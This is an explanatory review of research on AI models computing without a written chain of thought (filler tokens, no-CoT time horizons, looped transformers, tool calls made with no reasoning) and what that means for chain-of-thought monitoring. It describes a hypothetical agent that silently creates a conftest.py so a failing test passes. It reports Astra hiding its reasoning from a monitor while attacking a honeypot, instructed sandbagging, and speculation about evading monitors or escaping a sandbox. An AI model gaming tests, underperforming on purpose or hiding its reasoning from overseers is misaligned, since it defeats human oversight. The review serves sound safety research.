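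| Model | Two hops, no filler | Two hops, with filler | Three hops, no filler | Three hops, with filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% | 60% | 18% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 17% | 31% | 5% | 7% |

Like any longer prompt, the 300 extra tokens let the network compute more in parallel but don't add sequential steps. Writing the word "Texas" would feed that result back into the first layer. A dot can't do this, because the next token is a dot regardless of what the network has computed.

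Tasks that split into independent parts are well suited to this. To add the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon, the network can look up 74 at one position and 6 at another, in the same layers, and add them in a later layer. In a chained question, the second lookup needs the result of the first, so it is less obvious why filler helps. The extra positions may give the network several chances to retrieve the bridge early enough for the second lookup. Four-hop questions stayed at or near chance even with filler, as we would expect if filler doesn't let the network do more steps in sequence.

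Two questions that the researcher Leo Gao posed in 2023 show the difference between adding two facts and needing their sum to look up a third. The first asks for the sum of uranium's atomic number and the age at which the mathematician Euler died. Gemini 3 Pro and Opus 4.5 both got this right in 128 of 128 attempts without written reasoning. The second asks which element's atomic number equals Euler's age at death plus the number of faces on a cube. Gemini's success rate was 20% without filler and 80% with it, while Opus 4.5 failed every time.

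In 2023, Lanham and colleagues replaced reasoning text with filler dots and found no benefit. A 2024 experiment by Pfau and colleagues found that filler helped, but only in small models with special training. Recent frontier models seem to have learned to benefit from filler without anyone training them to do so.

### Reading what the model computes over the dots

Brauer and colleagues found the same ability in two large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, whose activations outsiders can inspect. On systems of equations, filler raised DeepSeek's accuracy from 31% to 61% and Kimi's from 18% to 36%. It helped less with sums of two recalled facts, adding 3 percentage points for DeepSeek and 8 for Kimi. Dots, numbers in order and the alphabet worked about equally well as filler. Scrambled sequences worked less well, and filler placed before the question did not help.

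A model can also write the filler itself. When the researchers gave the reasoning model Kimi K2.5 some examples and told it not to reason in words, it wrote its own filler in 71% of attempts. In those attempts, 25 counting tokens raised its accuracy on the equations from 28.7% to 45.8%.

The team used the logit lens to see what happens at these positions. This method converts a layer's activations into the words the model would favour if the network stopped there. When DeepSeek added two recalled numbers, the first appeared over the first few dots and the second over later dots. The sum appeared in the last layers, just before the answer. When DeepSeek got the answer wrong, both numbers still appeared but the sum did not, so it had recalled the facts but failed to combine them.

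The researchers then checked whether the model used this information. They took pairs of questions that added the same number to different recalled facts, and copied the stored activations at 100 dots from the first question to the second. The first question's answer rose from 96th to 11th place among the likely outputs for the second question, and the model gave it as its answer in 13% of cases. In sums of two recalled facts, copying only the 12 positions where the first number was easiest to read produced 93% of the effect of copying the whole filler region.

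In the equation task without filler, the intermediate values appeared in order at successively deeper layers of a single position. With filler, later values still appeared at deeper layers, but the values were spread across the dots. When DeepSeek wrote out its steps, each value appeared just before the model wrote it. We would expect this if filler lets the model do more computation in parallel but not more steps in sequence, although the comparison is visual and covers a single task.

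Brauer and colleagues could also recover the hidden values without knowing them beforehand. They collected the 50 words that stood out most across the filler positions, compared with other questions, and gave the list to a second language model that had not seen the question. Using the better of two such models, they recovered the values in 82 to 94% of cases, depending on the task and the model under study. For DeepSeek's sums of two facts, the second model recovered both numbers in 82.3% of cases from the full list but in 36.4% when the list contained only numbers, so it relied heavily on related words such as the names of elements.

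These rates apply to questions the model answered correctly and to contents with an obvious name, such as a number or a city. Developers who want to monitor agents this way would also need to recognize things like an intention to mislead the user, which may not correspond to a single word.

### A silent chain behind a tool call

Suppose the agent in the invoice example runs the test and gets the line "E assert 107.49 == 107.5". Pytest, a common program for running tests, puts an "E" at the start of lines that give the details of a failure. It also loads any file called conftest.py in the test folder before it runs the tests there. By combining these facts, the agent can create a conftest.py that forces the comparison to succeed without changing the program or the test file. The prompt doesn't mention pytest or conftest.py, and the agent writes no reasoning before its next tool call, which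 creates the file.

Pytest is the bridge here, as Texas was in the Dallas question. The experiments support the claim that a model can identify an unnamed thing from a description and use a second fact about it before writing anything. They also suggest that pytest and conftest.py should be easy to combine, because programmers often discuss them together. In the discussion below Greenblatt's post, one participant similarly argued that the information misaligned AIs need will often be missing from the prompt, but that its parts will be much more closely associated than the facts in trivia questions.

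Because these facts are so closely associated, the model may not need the bridge and could go straight from the form of the error message to conftest.py. A monitor that reads only the chain of thought would find nothing, whether or not the model used the bridge.

Some evidence also suggests that an unspoken intermediate result can determine which of two actions a model takes. Gurnee and colleagues showed Claude a record of choices between A and B, told it that the last outcome had made it happy or sad, and had it reply with one letter. They could read words such as "repeat" or "switch" in Claude's activations, and swapping these words between the happy and sad versions reversed the choice. But the prompt had told Claude to consider whether to repeat or switch, whereas nobody told the coding agent to consider conftest.py.

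The rest is extrapolated from question answering. In a two-hop question, the user asks for the second fact, but here the user asked for a repair. None of these experiments measured how often a model prefers such a trick to honest work. Trivia answers are also only a few tokens long, while the new file needs many tokens of code. The model only has to make the decision to create the file without verbalizing it, since it writes the file's name and contents in the tool call, where an action-only monitor can read them.

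Tool results can further reduce the number of steps an agent must do silently. If the agent lists the project folder and finds a file called pytest.ini, the bridge is now in the prompt and the agent has only one fact left to recall. By using actions to bring missing steps into the prompt, an agent might complete a chain too long for its activations alone without writing any reasoning. Those actions and their results would remain in the trajectory.

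Researchers could test the pytest case by swapping the bridge, as Gurnee and colleagues did with the spider and the ant. Unittest, another test runner, does not load conftest.py. If replacing pytest with unittest in the activations stopped the agent from creating the file, the unspoken fact must have contributed to the tool call.

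## How much a model can work out without writing

The no-CoT time horizon measures what a model can do without writing any reasoning, in terms of how long the same work takes a person. A model with a horizon of eight minutes solves about half of the problems that take a person eight minutes, though the model itself may answer in a second or two.

### From test scores to a time horizon

Researchers start with problems for which they know or can estimate how long people take, from a few seconds to several hours. They then stop the model from writing out its reasoning. Some models have a setting that switches reasoning off. With others, researchers tell the model to answer immediately and check that it used no hidden reasoning tokens. On multiple-choice questions, they also correct for guessing. With four options, a raw score of 40% becomes (40 − 25) / (100 − 25), or 20%.

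The last step is to fit a curve to the scores. Researchers use a logistic curve, in which the log-odds of success, ln(p / (1 − p)), fall in a straight line as the logarithm of the human time rises. Suppose the line for problems that take t minutes is

log-odds = 3 − log₂ t

At 8 minutes the log-odds are 0, a success rate of 50%, so the horizon is 8 minutes. At 2 minutes the log-odds are 2, a success rate of about 88%, and at 32 minutes they are −2, a success rate of about 12%.

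A model's 50% horizon can make it look more dependable than it is. This model's 50% horizon is 8 minutes, but it reaches 80% only on problems of up to about 3 minutes. If its log-odds of success fell half as much with each doubling of problem time, and its 50% horizon stayed at 8 minutes, its 80% horizon would be just over 1 minute.

### Measurements in mathematics

In *Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)*, published in December 2025, Ryan Greenblatt estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 3.5 minutes. He used competition problems and had Opus 4.5, with reasoning switched on, estimate how long each would take a typical participant in the AIME, an American contest for strong school students. He also found that horizons had been doubling about every nine months. If every time estimate is double the true time, the true horizon is half as long, but the doubling time stays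 the same.

At that rate, we would expect a horizon of about 7 minutes in September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Astra before its release and estimated its horizon at 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

AISI's December 2026 report gives a higher estimate for Astra, about 40 minutes, and estimates of 6 minutes or less for the earlier models it tested. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), explains that these are estimates of how long the problems would take students who do well in maths competitions. The difference between 30.9 and 40 minutes is small for this kind of measurement. Outside researchers ran Astra on 897 competition problems and estimated 24 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval of 17 to 41 minutes, which includes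 both of AISI's figures for Astra.

AISI warned that the horizon figure in the system card may be too high. Astra's training data may have contained some of the test problems or close copies of them (contamination), so the model could have remembered answers instead of working them out. AISI also had limited time and did not complete its tests of Astra as an agent.

Even an uncontaminated maths score would be only a rough guide to how much an agent can work out without writing, because a model might be much better at competition problems than at an agent's tasks. A competition problem includes all the information needed to solve it and has one correct answer, while an agent has to decide what to look for, interpret tool results that may be incomplete and choose among actions whose effects it can't be sure of.

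### Why Astra's overall horizon is hard to pin down

The outside researchers wanted a figure that covered more than maths, so *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* reports results on 37 benchmarks, including chess puzzles, programming and spotting sabotage by other agents. In 31 of them, the model answers with a single token. In the other 6, it writes a longer answer, such as a program, without writing out any reasoning first.

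Astra scored at least 98% on ten of the benchmarks, while GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model, had done so on only four. Fitting a logistic curve requires problems the model fails as well as problems it solves, and the suite no longer had enough long, hard problems. The researchers therefore ran the fit again with ten imaginary benchmarks, containing problems of 2 to 96 hours, and assumed Astra would fail all of them.

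| Benchmarks used in the fit | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 31 with one-token answers | 2.5 hours | 1.0 minute |
| The same 31 plus 10 imaginary ones | 18.7 minutes | 1.5 minutes |
| All 37 | 4.1 hours | 1.1 minutes |
| All 37 plus 10 imaginary ones | 25.4 minutes | 1.8 minutes |

When they instead removed the benchmarks that Astra had nearly solved, the 50% horizon was 9.2 minutes, which is probably too low because it leaves out what the model does best. They conclude that the true figure is between 8 minutes and 1 hour, and probably between 15 and 40 minutes.

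One reader objected that the imaginary failures largely determine this result and that, judging from the existing scores, Astra might well solve half of any new problems that take 2 to 4 hours. The reader would say only that Astra has no well-defined horizon, and that if it did, it would probably be above 8 minutes. The researchers replied that Astra already does badly on some short puzzles, such as sudoku, and would presumably fail longer versions. Adding just one imaginary benchmark of 32-hour problems lowers their middle estimate from 7.2 hours to 1.6 hours.

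The 80% horizon hardly depends on the imaginary benchmarks. It stays between 1 and 2 minutes in all four fits, although the confidence intervals run from a few seconds to about 5 minutes. The two horizons are so far apart because Astra's success rate falls slowly as problems get longer. In the first fit, the log-odds of success drop by about 0.2 with each doubling of human time, compared with 1 in the worked example. Astra solves many problems that take people an hour and fails many that take them two minutes, so the time a problem takes people is a poor predictor of whether Astra can solve it.

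Astra's ability varies widely between tasks. Its horizon is about 15 seconds for KenKen, a number puzzle in which every entry constrains the others. It is about 13 minutes, with an interval from 6 minutes to 4 hours, for turning a plain-English request into a shell command, which is close to what a coding agent does at each step. It is 2.6 hours for judging from an agent's actions alone whether the agent committed sabotage, but this is not an advance over GPT-5.5, which caught 56% of cases compared with Astra's 54%.

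Astra made no errors on chains of up to ten lookups, whereas GPT-5.5 got 63% of such questions right. Astra also did better on competition maths problems when filler followed the question. Adding 100 counting tokens raised its score by 9.5 percentage points and adding 500 raised it by 12.4, but 1,000 brought no further gain. A maths horizon measured without filler is therefore somewhat too low. However, on a set of numerical questions about strategy, ten counting tokens lowered the score by 14 points.

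This growth doesn't matter for a decision as simple as the invoice edit, because a programmer needs only a few seconds to think of changing the expected total, which is well within the horizon of models from 2025. A longer horizon matters for acts that need preparation. For example, a programmer might need half an hour to find a change to the program that passes every test and looks like a repair but leaves the fault in place. Readers of the outside estimate disagreed about how much an AI could do with that much planning. One thought that even four minutes of human planning is enough to consider which harmless-looking actions would reveal a way out of a sandbox, and that an agent on a long task could do this repeatedly. Another thought that 15 to 60 minutes is too little to evade good monitors or plan an escape if companies are competent.

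### What makes the horizon grow

OpenAI's November 2026 study looked for causes in pretraining, architecture, reinforcement learning and data generated by other models. It tracked no-CoT capability (how well a model does without writing out its reasoning) and CoT controllability (how well it follows instructions about what its reasoning text contains), both of which should affect monitorability.

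Better pretraining and some architecture changes improved no-CoT capability. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at a task, and training on model-written text can both increase controllability. The researchers call both measures imperfect stand-ins for monitorability, but they conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their chain of thought as developers scale them up.

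Pretraining is the long first phase of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token in an enormous collection of text. Developers measure its success by perplexity, and a lower perplexity means better predictions. Perplexity is the exponential of the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A model with a perplexity of 8 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens.

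A plausible reason why lower perplexity goes with a longer horizon is that written text often leaves out intermediate steps. A textbook may go from an equation straight to its solution, and a bug report from a symptom to the faulty line. To predict the first token of the solution, the model has to work out as much as it can within one forward pass. Some of the improvement in perplexity must therefore come from steps the model has learned to carry out internally.

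In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects evidence that, across companies, the perplexity of a base model (the model after pretraining) correlates strongly with the finished model's no-CoT ability. draganover also calls on all frontier developers to publish this relationship for their own models, as OpenAI has done. The correlation can't separate the effect of perplexity from other differences between models. It is still bad news for monitoring, because a developer can decide not to train on the content of the chain of thought but is very unlikely to give up better pretraining, which improves a model at nearly everything.

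A model with a long horizon may still write out its reasoning. Controllability matters because a model that can do a task silently and choose what it writes could leave out its reasoning or write something else in its place.

### Recurrent depth

Architectural changes can lengthen the horizon more directly by letting the network take more steps between tokens. A looped transformer, for example, has recurrent depth, meaning that it runs some of its layers repeatedly.

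In a model with 60 layers, layers 21 to 40 might form the loop. The first 20 layers process the prompt as usual. Their output then goes through layers 21 to 40 three times, with the activations from layer 40 fed back into layer 21 after each of the first two rounds. The last 20 layers then compute the probabilities for the next token. The forward pass goes through 100 layers, although the model only stores 60.

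Suppose that, in the question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, Texas first appears in the activations at layer 38. An ordinary network has 22 layers left to find the capital. The looped network can pass its representation of Texas back to layer 21 and use the whole block again. Biran and colleagues did much the same by hand when they copied late activations into an earlier layer.

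The intermediate rounds are partly readable. Ruixiang Zhang (2026), in *Decoding Looped Transformers Better for (Almost) Free*, points out that the activations after each round can yield a next-token prediction. Comparing an early round's prediction with the final one improved accuracy, for instance from 61.88% to 73.33% on AIME 2024 problems for a small looped model called Ouro-2.6B-Thinking. In principle, a developer could also use these predictions to see at which round a model settles on a tool call, but they would not reveal why the model chose it.

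More rounds do not always help. *Scaling to Tens of Thousands of Test-Time Iterations with Loop-Native Attention Residuals* (Liu, 2026) describes "latent overthinking", in which later rounds overwrite correct intermediate results and can undo a finished solution. Liu's remedy is a connection that learns which earlier results to keep and how much of each update to accept. With it, a model of only 7 million parameters solved 97.9% of a set of very hard sudoku puzzles and kept improving beyond 20,000 effective steps. Astra, which is far larger, solved 31% of the sudoku puzzles in the outside tests without writing. The comparison is loose because the puzzles were different and Liu trained the small model for this kind of task, but it suggests that extra depth can help a lot when a problem consists of many dependent steps.

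### Continuous latent reasoning

Recurrent depth adds steps within a forward pass, but the model still produces a token at the end of each pass. In continuous latent reasoning, the model skips the token and feeds the last layer's activations back into the first layer. It may do this many times before it writes anything.

A model can carry much more information from one step to the next if it passes on its activations instead of a token. One token from a vocabulary of 200,000 conveys at most about 17.6 bits, whereas the activations at one position consist of thousands of numbers. But passing on activations leaves no text for a person to read at those steps.

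Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* adapts a measure from Brown-Cohen and colleagues that puts all these designs on one scale. If we count in layers for simplicity, the ordinary 60-layer model has a depth of 60 and the looped version has a depth of 100. If the ordinary model fed its activations back for 50 passes before writing, its depth would be 3,000.

A third design removes the limit while still producing text. *Recurrent Looped Transformer* (Yifan Zhang, 2026) proposes a network whose second half, the decoder, passes its final activations from each token to the next, through both the prompt and the response. If the decoder has L layers, the unbroken chain after t tokens is t × L layers long, or 20,000 layers for a 20-layer decoder after 1,000 tokens. Such a model would still write an ordinary chain of thought, so nobody could tell from a transcript how much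 it had carried forward outside the text. Zhang notes that gains in reasoning from this design "remain to be established".

### How far Astra uses recurrent depth

Shortly before Astra's release, the technology news site The Information reported that the model uses recurrent depth and that the technique makes its thinking harder to see. OpenAI disputed the report, according to Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026). The company acknowledged that Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models, but said this was not intentional.

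Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, then wrote that the depth of the computation graph in OpenAI's frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of that of GPT-4, a 2023 model. If GPT-4 had 100 layers, Astra could run at most 200 between tokens. That would allow a block of layers to run two or three times, but not dozens of passes of continuous latent reasoning. Outsiders can't verify Pachocki's claim because OpenAI has not published the architecture.

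Astra's shorter reasoning texts don't show that it loops much. In *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, Sebastian Raschka (2026) separates the looped design from the rumour that it hides the model's reasoning. More capable models make fewer mistakes and backtrack less, so they need to write less. Luna, a model in the GPT-5.6 family, uses 80% more tokens than Sol to reach similar performance, and Raschka observes that nobody calls Sol less interpretable because of this. This argument explains why the texts got shorter, but not why Astra can solve so much more when it writes nothing.

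### The dispute over Astra's jump

Tomek Korbak, who worked on the question at OpenAI, wrote in September that monitorability had fallen because of a jump in intelligence, not because of changes in architecture or direct training pressure on the chain of thought. He reported that CoT controllability and no-CoT capability had risen together over several generations of models. Pachocki, also at OpenAI, named better pretraining as one of several factors in the fall, because it makes models smarter even when they don't verbalize their reasoning.

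AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that capability explains much of the decline but thinks something else must have contributed. He would have expected a maths horizon of 5 to 9 minutes based on Astra's general ability, which is close to what Greenblatt's doubling rate gives, but AISI measured about 31 minutes. He also notes that controllability increased during Astra's reinforcement learning, whereas OpenAI had reported in March 2026 that it quickly decreases with more post-training (the training that follows pretraining). OpenAI also changed the architecture slightly.

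The gap between 7 and 31 minutes is the best evidence that capability alone is not enough, but two uncertainties weaken it. Contamination could account for part of the gap, as AISI warned, and Greenblatt and AISI may have measured human times differently. Comparing Astra with Sol avoids the second problem because AISI tested both models, and Astra's 31-minute horizon is more than eight times Sol's 3.6 minutes.

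Contamination probably doesn't explain the whole jump, since outside benchmarks show that Astra improved on much more than competition maths. Scores rose from 44% to 100% on questions about cause and effect, from 34% to 78% on chess puzzles and from 1% to 55% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual pattern puzzles. Several of these tasks involve long chains of dependent steps, where extra depth should help. But sudoku does too, and Astra gained only 6 points over GPT-5.5 on it. The results are about as consistent with a modest amount of looping as with a better-trained network of the usual kind.

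OpenAI's November study, which Korbak co-authored, found that some architectural changes improve no-CoT reasoning. This is consistent with his view of Astra only if the changes in Astra were too small to matter much. One way to check is to compare Astra with the trend between perplexity and no-CoT capability in earlier models. If Astra fits the trend, better pretraining is enough to explain its horizon. If its no-CoT capability is far above the trend, something else contributed, and training a version of Astra without the loop would show whether the architecture was responsible.

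If the horizon grows because of a loop in the architecture, developers could remove the loop from the next model, though this would reduce performance. If OpenAI is right and the horizon grows with capability itself, each better model will be able to do more without writing, whatever its architecture. Mowshowitz considers the second possibility worse.

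## Tool calls decided before or without any reasoning text

Most of an agent's tool calls, like the invoice edit, are simple enough that current models can choose them without writing anything first. Sometimes the model sends the call with no text before it. Other times it writes a paragraph first, but it had already more or less made the choice when it started writing.

### How thinking and tool calls alternate

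Some models, such as Claude Haiku 4.5, can reason in writing before their first tool call but not between calls. When a request takes ten rounds, the later calls come without any new reasoning. Newer models can also reason in writing after each tool result, which Anthropic's developer guide *Thinking* calls interleaved thinking. However, in the mode that current Claude models use, no turn has to begin with reasoning. On the invoice task, an agent might run the test with a bare call, meaning a tool call with no reasoning text before it in the same round. It might then reason about the error message, edit a file and rerun the test with another bare call.

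Developers can use an effort setting to influence how often a model skips thinking. According to Anthropic's *Steering thinking*, the Claude models of mid-2026 always think at the two highest levels and almost always at the default level. At the lowest level, they skip thinking on tasks they judge to be simple. A harness can also instruct the model to answer individual messages without deliberating, and the guide suggests doing this for routine confirmations.

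A simple step can be dangerous. The command that deletes a customer database is one short line, and a model may need no written reasoning to produce it. A model may also confirm 99 routine actions and then approve a destructive one. If a model writes out its reasoning only when a task is hard, there will be no reasoning to review for steps that are easy but harmful.

Some settings remove the reasoning text altogether. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* lists three models that developers can run with reasoning switched off: GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't have this option. In Chat Completions, one of OpenAI's two main interfaces, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna can call tools only when reasoning is off, so their tool calls there never come with reasoning text. Developers can force some Claude models to call a tool, and the response then starts with the call and contains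 no thinking. The newest Claude models reject such requests.

Short reasoning is also cheaper and faster, because providers bill reasoning as output and users have to wait for it. In *TraceLab*, Zhu, Jacob and colleagues recorded 357,161 model steps from 43 developers' daily work with Claude Code and Codex. The median step produced 214 tokens, including any reasoning and the tool call itself. Codex's totals imply an average of about 170 reasoning tokens per step, roughly a short paragraph, though many steps may have had none. Cutting that reasoning would save little money, because all output made up only 11% of the estimated cost. Most of the rest came from rereading the growing conversation at every step.

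### Missing text in GPT-6 Astra

In tests with no incentive to evade monitoring, OpenAI found that Astra produced empty or nearly empty chains of thought more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, especially at medium effort. This accounts for much of Astra's lower CoT monitorability. In several tests, the monitorability gap largely closed when the researchers compared texts of similar length, so the main problem in those tests was how little Astra wrote.

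Another test in the system card examined how Astra behaves when it knows that a monitor is reading its reasoning. The testers used a honeypot, a deliberately vulnerable decoy system that the agent was not supposed to touch. Astra rarely attacked it unprompted, so they instructed it to do so. In one version, they added a message saying that a monitor would see only its reasoning text. The message did not ask Astra to hide anything, but Astra wrote far fewer reasoning tokens. Some successful attacks at the highest effort settings consisted only of tool calls.

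OpenAI calls this result surprising but doesn't report how many such runs there were. The result shows that a high effort setting doesn't guarantee any reasoning text. It is weaker evidence about what Astra would do on its own, because the testers chose the harmful goal. A model that has just been ordered to attack something may also take a remark about a monitor as a hint not to write out its reasoning.

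The effect also depended on the task. In a separate test, the testers told Astra to deliberately do badly on multiple-choice questions. Also telling it that its reasoning was monitored made little difference to how often a monitor noticed. In both tests, monitors of the reasoning text caught much less when the testers explicitly told the model to avoid detection.

### How common bare calls are in ordinary use

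There doesn't seem to be a published figure for the share of tool calls in ordinary work that agents make without any reasoning text, but the data to calculate one may exist. *AgentLogs* (2026) contains 28.5 million tool calls from 635,886 sessions on public software projects, along with the agents' reasoning text. Nearly all of the sessions come from GitHub's Copilot cloud agent. *SWE-chat* (2026) covers a wider range of agents and has 2 million calls from almost 18,000 sessions, but only about 6,600 of those sessions include reasoning text.

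Anyone who counts bare calls from such logs has to distinguish reasoning text that the model didn't write from text that the provider didn't pass on. OpenAI reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found up to 80% of Astra's reasoning summaries missing on long simulated cyberattacks. A customer who treated every missing summary as a bare call would greatly overstate the number of bare calls.

Claude's logs can lead to the opposite error. A response has no thinking block if Claude skipped thinking, and an empty one if Claude thought and the developer left the display at its usual setting. This should make bare calls easy to identify, but several recent Claude models also write short progress notes for the user between calls, and under that setting these arrive as empty blocks too. Someone who counted every empty block as reasoning would miss bare calls that followed only a note such as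 "Editing the test file now".

The number of tool calls recorded as having no reasoning text also depends on whether an analyst counts by step or by call. Zhu and colleagues recorded an average of 1.2 tool calls per step, because a model can issue several calls at once. If a model writes one sentence and then reads four files, an analyst could record four calls with reasoning, or one with and three without. GPT-6 models can also keep reasoning while a tool runs, so the text just before a call may be about something else.

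### Which calls to count

The share of bare calls could mislead even if it is measured accurately, because most calls in a run are harmless. Suppose an agent makes 200 calls on a task, 150 of them bare. Nearly all the bare calls read files, list folders or rerun tests. Only four calls in the run could do real damage, such as deleting data or changing a test, and one of those is bare. Then 75% of all calls lack reasoning text, but only 25% of the risky ones do. Another agent could have a low share of bare calls overall but a high share among its risky calls.

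| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| All tool calls | 200 | 200 |
| Bare calls | 150 (75%) | 20 (10%) |
| Consequential calls | 4 | 4 |
| Consequential calls that are bare | 1 (25%) | 3 (75%) |

Agent B is the harder of the two to monitor through reasoning text, because it writes about its routine steps but writes no reasoning before three of its four risky ones. A developer who compared only the overall shares would conclude that B is much easier to monitor.

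The second percentage is harder to measure. The analyst has to decide which calls are consequential from what they do, before looking at the reasoning. Otherwise, a call could be counted as consequential because of an alarming sentence in the reasoning, and bare calls would be left out of the sample. Four calls are also far too few, since one bare call out of four gives a 95% confidence interval of about 1% to 81%. With 100 bare calls out of 400, collected over many independent runs, the interval would narrow to about 21% to 29%.

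The count should also exclude tool calls made without reasoning text if they carry out a plan from an earlier round and that plan still explains them.

### Cutting the text short

Text that comes before a tool call may not have influenced the call. The oldest way to check is the truncation test from 2023, in which Lanham and colleagues cut a model's reasoning short and made it answer early.

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) combined this test with two others on two large open models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. At each point in the text, they forced the model to answer, used a probe to predict its final answer from the activations, and asked a second language model whether the text so far had indicated an answer. A wide gap between the probe's results and the second model's would mean that the tested model had an answer before its text revealed one. The researchers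 call such reasoning performative.

The results differed between two sets of multiple-choice questions. On MMLU-Redux, which mostly tests recall, the probe and the forced answers were accurate almost from the start, long before the reader could tell what the answer would be. On GPQA-Diamond, which contains graduate-level science problems that usually take several steps, the probe, the forced answers and the reader all began near chance and improved gradually.

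The researchers compared how quickly the probe's accuracy and the reader's accuracy rose over the course of the text. A difference near zero means the text revealed the answer about as fast as the model arrived at it. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on the recall questions and 0.012 on the science problems. For GPT-OSS, it was 0.435 and 0.227, so its text lagged somewhat even on the hard questions.

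On a recall question about the meaning of the term "New World Order", the probe gave DeepSeek-R1's eventual answer a probability of over 90% before the model had written anything. The model then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, but the probability barely changed. In 215 of 522 recall questions, the probe's probability for DeepSeek-R1's eventual answer stayed above 90% from start to finish.

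Much of this text was unnecessary to answer correctly. Stopping DeepSeek-R1 as soon as the probe reached 95% confidence saved 68% of the tokens on the recall questions and kept 97% of its original performance. On the science problems, stopping at 80% confidence also kept 97% of performance but saved only 50% of the tokens.

The probe could predict larger models' answers earlier. On the recall questions, it was already accurate at the start of the reasoning text for the full DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters), but close to chance for a version with 1.5 billion. A large model may simply recall an answer that a small model has to work out. As models improve, we therefore expect more of their choices to be settled before the text begins, including choices about tool calls, although the experiment covered only exam questions.

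### Predicting a tool call before the first word

Esakkiraja and colleagues gave two small open reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, a user's request and a list of tools. Each model had to decide whether to call a tool or do something else, such as answer directly or ask for missing information. The researchers recorded the activations just before the first reasoning token and trained a linear probe on them to predict the choice.

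Such a probe multiplies each number in the activations x by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

p(tool call) = 1 / (1 + e^(−w·x))

Training adjusts only the weights w. Because the probe can do little more than add, a good score suggests that the information was already present in a simple form rather than computed by the probe.

Esakkiraja and colleagues measured the probe's success by AUROC, the probability that it gives a higher score to a randomly chosen case with a tool call than to one without. Guessing gives an AUROC of 50%. Before the model had written anything, the probe's AUROC was over 90% in all four combinations of model and benchmark, and over 95% in three. It dipped after about 5% of the reasoning text, then rose to almost 100% by the end. The probe's predictions before the reasoning text matched its predictions at the end in more than 80%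 of cases.

*Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) reports a similar result for refusal decisions. A linear probe on the first token of the reasoning text predicted whether a model would refuse or comply, with an AUROC between 84% and 95% depending on the model.

The probes in both studies may have detected an input to the decision rather than the decision itself. The safety study mixed harmful and harmless requests, so a probe that only recognized harmful ones would predict most refusals. In the tool experiment, the right choice depends largely on whether one of the listed tools fits the request, so a probe could score well by detecting a good fit.

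*How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (2026) compares closely matched requests inside long agent prompts and identifies an activation pattern that leads to tool calls across different tools and subjects. According to the paper, the surrounding prompt, with its instructions and tool descriptions, gives the model a default tendency to call a tool, and the meaning of the request suppresses that tendency when no call is needed. On this account, some calls without reasoning text happen because nothing in the request suppressed the default.

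### Pushing the choice in the other direction

To find out whether the early signal affects behaviour, Esakkiraja and colleagues changed it. They averaged the activations before the text for cases that ended in a tool call, did the same for cases that didn't, and subtracted the second average from the first. The result is a direction v in the activations. They then added a multiple of it while the model ran:

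h′ = h + αv

Here h stands for the original activations. A positive α pushes the model towards a tool call and a negative α pushes it away.

| Strongest push | Calls prevented | Calls added |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 26% | 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 58% | 79% |

The percentages are the share of 100 test cases in which the model changed its choice. When2Call and BFCL are the two benchmarks. A direction taken from an unrelated true-or-false task changed none of the choices, so the effect was not just a result of disturbing the network.

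The reasoning text usually changed to fit the new choice. In one case, the user asked the model to play the song "Baby Shark", but the only available tool set the volume. Without the push, Qwen3-4B wrote that it couldn't play music. With the push, it noted the same mismatch but justified calling the tool anyway, and set the volume to 100. Two other language models judged changes of this kind. They agreed on what had happened in 58 When2Call cases where the push had added a call. In 53 of these, they found that Qwen3-4B had invented facts, values or wishes of the user, and in the other 5 that it had dismissed an obvious obstacle.

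A monitor that read only the "Baby Shark" text would find a poor argument for setting the volume, with no sign that an outside influence had produced it. This is a serious problem for anyone who treats the text as an explanation. But the experimenters introduced that influence, so the test doesn't show how often models in normal use justify choices they have already made.

It also doesn't show that the choice was complete before the text began. The researchers computed the direction from activations before the text, but they added it throughout, including while the model was writing, so each reasoning token gave the push another chance to take effect. With reasoning switched off, the strongest push added calls in 29% of Qwen3-4B's When2Call cases, compared with 62% when the model reasoned first. The effect should not have doubled if the text played no part in the choice.

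### Evidence for short-range planning

In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) looked for early answers across 12 kinds of task and often failed to find them. They trained small add-on networks on the activations at each point in the text to predict the final answer, the next few tokens and the length of the reasoning. They used Qwen3-32B and a smaller model that they trained on these tasks to reason briefly and decisively. They regarded the smaller model as an upper limit on how far ahead a model might plan.

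In one task, the model had to say whether a digit occurs an even or odd number of times in a sequence. Prediction accuracy stayed at about 50%, which is chance, until the model had counted the last digit, and then rose above 90%. In another task, the model had to decide whether a chain of links connects two points, and the answer became readable only after the model had traced a complete path. Without any reasoning text, models did little better than chance on either task.

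A model cannot make a good guess on the counting task, because each further occurrence of the digit reverses the answer. On easier questions, Xu and colleagues did find early signals, which they describe as a rough impression based on familiar patterns rather than a worked-out plan. They also used such signals to decide when Qwen3-32B could skip its reasoning, which it could do in up to 16.2% of cases with almost no loss of accuracy.

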